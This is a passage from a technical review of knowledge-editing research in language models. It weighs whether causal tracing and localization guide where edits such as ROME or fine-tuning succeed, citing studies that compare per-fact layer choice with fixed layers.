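Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit at a chosen location is evidence that the behaviour is located there. Their example was truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. An existing method selects the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best distinguishes true answers from false ones, then shifts their activity towards the average for true answers.

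Shifting the chosen heads by a fixed rule made the model's answers much more truthful and informative than shifting 16 random heads, and the difference was highly significant. But the rule might suit some heads better than others, so Wang and Veitch replaced it with an edit optimized on pairs of true and false answers and restricted to the same heads. With this edit, the chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, and so did many of the random sets. When they optimized edits to single heads, 5 of 24 randomly selected heads matched that fine-tuning.

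An edit's success at one location is thus weak evidence unless edits elsewhere do worse. Even then, a weak editing method can succeed at only one location when a stronger method would succeed at many. ROME is a strong method because it optimizes a new vector for each edit, so its success at layer 17 is, by itself, little evidence about where the fact is stored. Wang and Veitch's experiment shows how this kind of evidence can mislead, but it may not apply to single facts, because they edited attention heads and studied truthfulness, which is a much broader property.

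### A defence of localization

Other methods of localization may be better guides to editing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing doesn't help. Fine-tuning only the components it selected often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They argue that methods based on the final output tend to select the components that extract an answer, while a lasting edit has to change the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up.

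They found the lookup layers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by studying intermediate states. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the model's states, and chose the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they first identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, then chose the MLP layers that contributed most through those components.

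Models were fine-tuned on new answers for 16 or 64 athletes, then tested with multiple-choice questions, which change the format more than a paraphrase does. When the lookup layers were edited, the models gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than with any other selection. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers also worked best for both multiple-choice questions and ordinary paraphrases.

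Guo and colleagues found further support in a relearning test. They retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The original facts seem to have remained in the models more often after the edits guided by causal tracing.

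These results are good evidence that the stage of recall affects how well an edit generalizes. They don't contradict Hase and colleagues, who tested whether tracing an individual fact helps in editing that fact, whereas Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for many facts. Guo and colleagues also used fine-tuning, which may be more sensitive than ROME to which layers are edited.

### How much choosing a layer for each fact could gain

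Even a perfect method for finding each fact's best layer would help only if editing there worked noticeably better than editing every fact at the same layer. To test this, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with a corrected version of ROME. They then compared the results at each fact's best layer with the results at the single layer that worked best on average.

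On CounterFact, editing each fact at its best layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 100% in all three models. Using one fixed layer for every fact gave 98.7% in GPT-2 XL and at least 99.9% in the other two, so choosing the layer per fact would have added at most 1.3 points. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where accuracy was 89.0% with the best layer for each fact and 82.6% with a fixed layer in GPT-2 XL, and 93.0% and 85.4% in Gemma3-12B. These gaps are somewhat inflated, because the highest of many scores for a fact is partly high by chance.

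This comparison fills part of the gap left by the regressions because it compares layers for the same fact. But it uses accuracy on the edited prompt, which is again close to its maximum and leaves less room for improvement than accuracy on paraphrases. In GPT-2 XL, the best fixed layer reached 88.4% on zsRE paraphrases and 80.3% on CounterFact paraphrases. Datta and colleagues don't report how much choosing a layer for each fact would improve these figures.

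The best fixed layer for paraphrases also varied between models and datasets:

| Model | zsRE paraphrases | CounterFact paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17 | 18 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 6 | 15 |
| Gemma3-12B | 40 | 40 |

The layers for GPT-2 XL match the average trace almost exactly, but layer 40 in Gemma3-12B is far from the early-to-middle layers where traces usually show the early peak. The agreement that Meng and colleagues found on average may therefore not hold for every model.

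Average traces still contain some useful information. Datta and colleagues report that layers chosen by causal tracing gave better edits than randomly chosen ones. Their own method, which compares the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer, did better still. In GPT-2 XL, it raised an overall editing score by about 2% on average relative to causal tracing.

### How researchers choose layers now

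Many editing tools still rely on average traces. *EasyEdit* (2023), a widely used framework, applies ROME edits to layer 5 of Llama-2-7B by default, based on causal tracing. *Moir* (2026) traces each model separately and edits the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect. Its trace of Llama-3.1-8B peaked at layer 4.

Other researchers test edits and keep the layer that works best. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, cite Hase and colleagues as their reason for doing this. They made 1,000 separate CounterFact edits at every layer of Llama-3-8B and found that layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) gave the best combination of success, generalization and specificity. Layer 1 was also best in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had recommended layer 5.

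Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Circuit-Diff* uses layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, a range chosen from the severing test, but also tests eight candidate ranges on the same 1,000 facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares average tracing and editing profiles across windows of layers in two diffusion models. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well beyond the layers with large tracing effects. The researchers therefore chose where to edit by measuring the edits themselves.

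A few methods choose layers separately for each input. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) selects the layer whose MLP responds most strongly to the fact, then edits that layer and its two neighbours. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests Gemma3 and compares choosing layers for each input with using a fixed set from causal tracing. Choosing for each input raised success on the edited inputs from 95.2% to 96.0%, but lowered the main measure of generalization from 93.3% to 91.1%. The last three layers, a common default for that type of editor, scored 94.8% and 93.1%, so the choice of layers made little difference on these measures.

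Traces have also guided edits of rules that a model should apply in several forms. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces each rule as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance. In Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, the average traces peaked in earlier layers for formulas and descriptions and in the middle layers for instances, and the method edits different groups of layers accordingly. But each form has its own target answer, so the difference could come from the change of task as much as from the change of wording.
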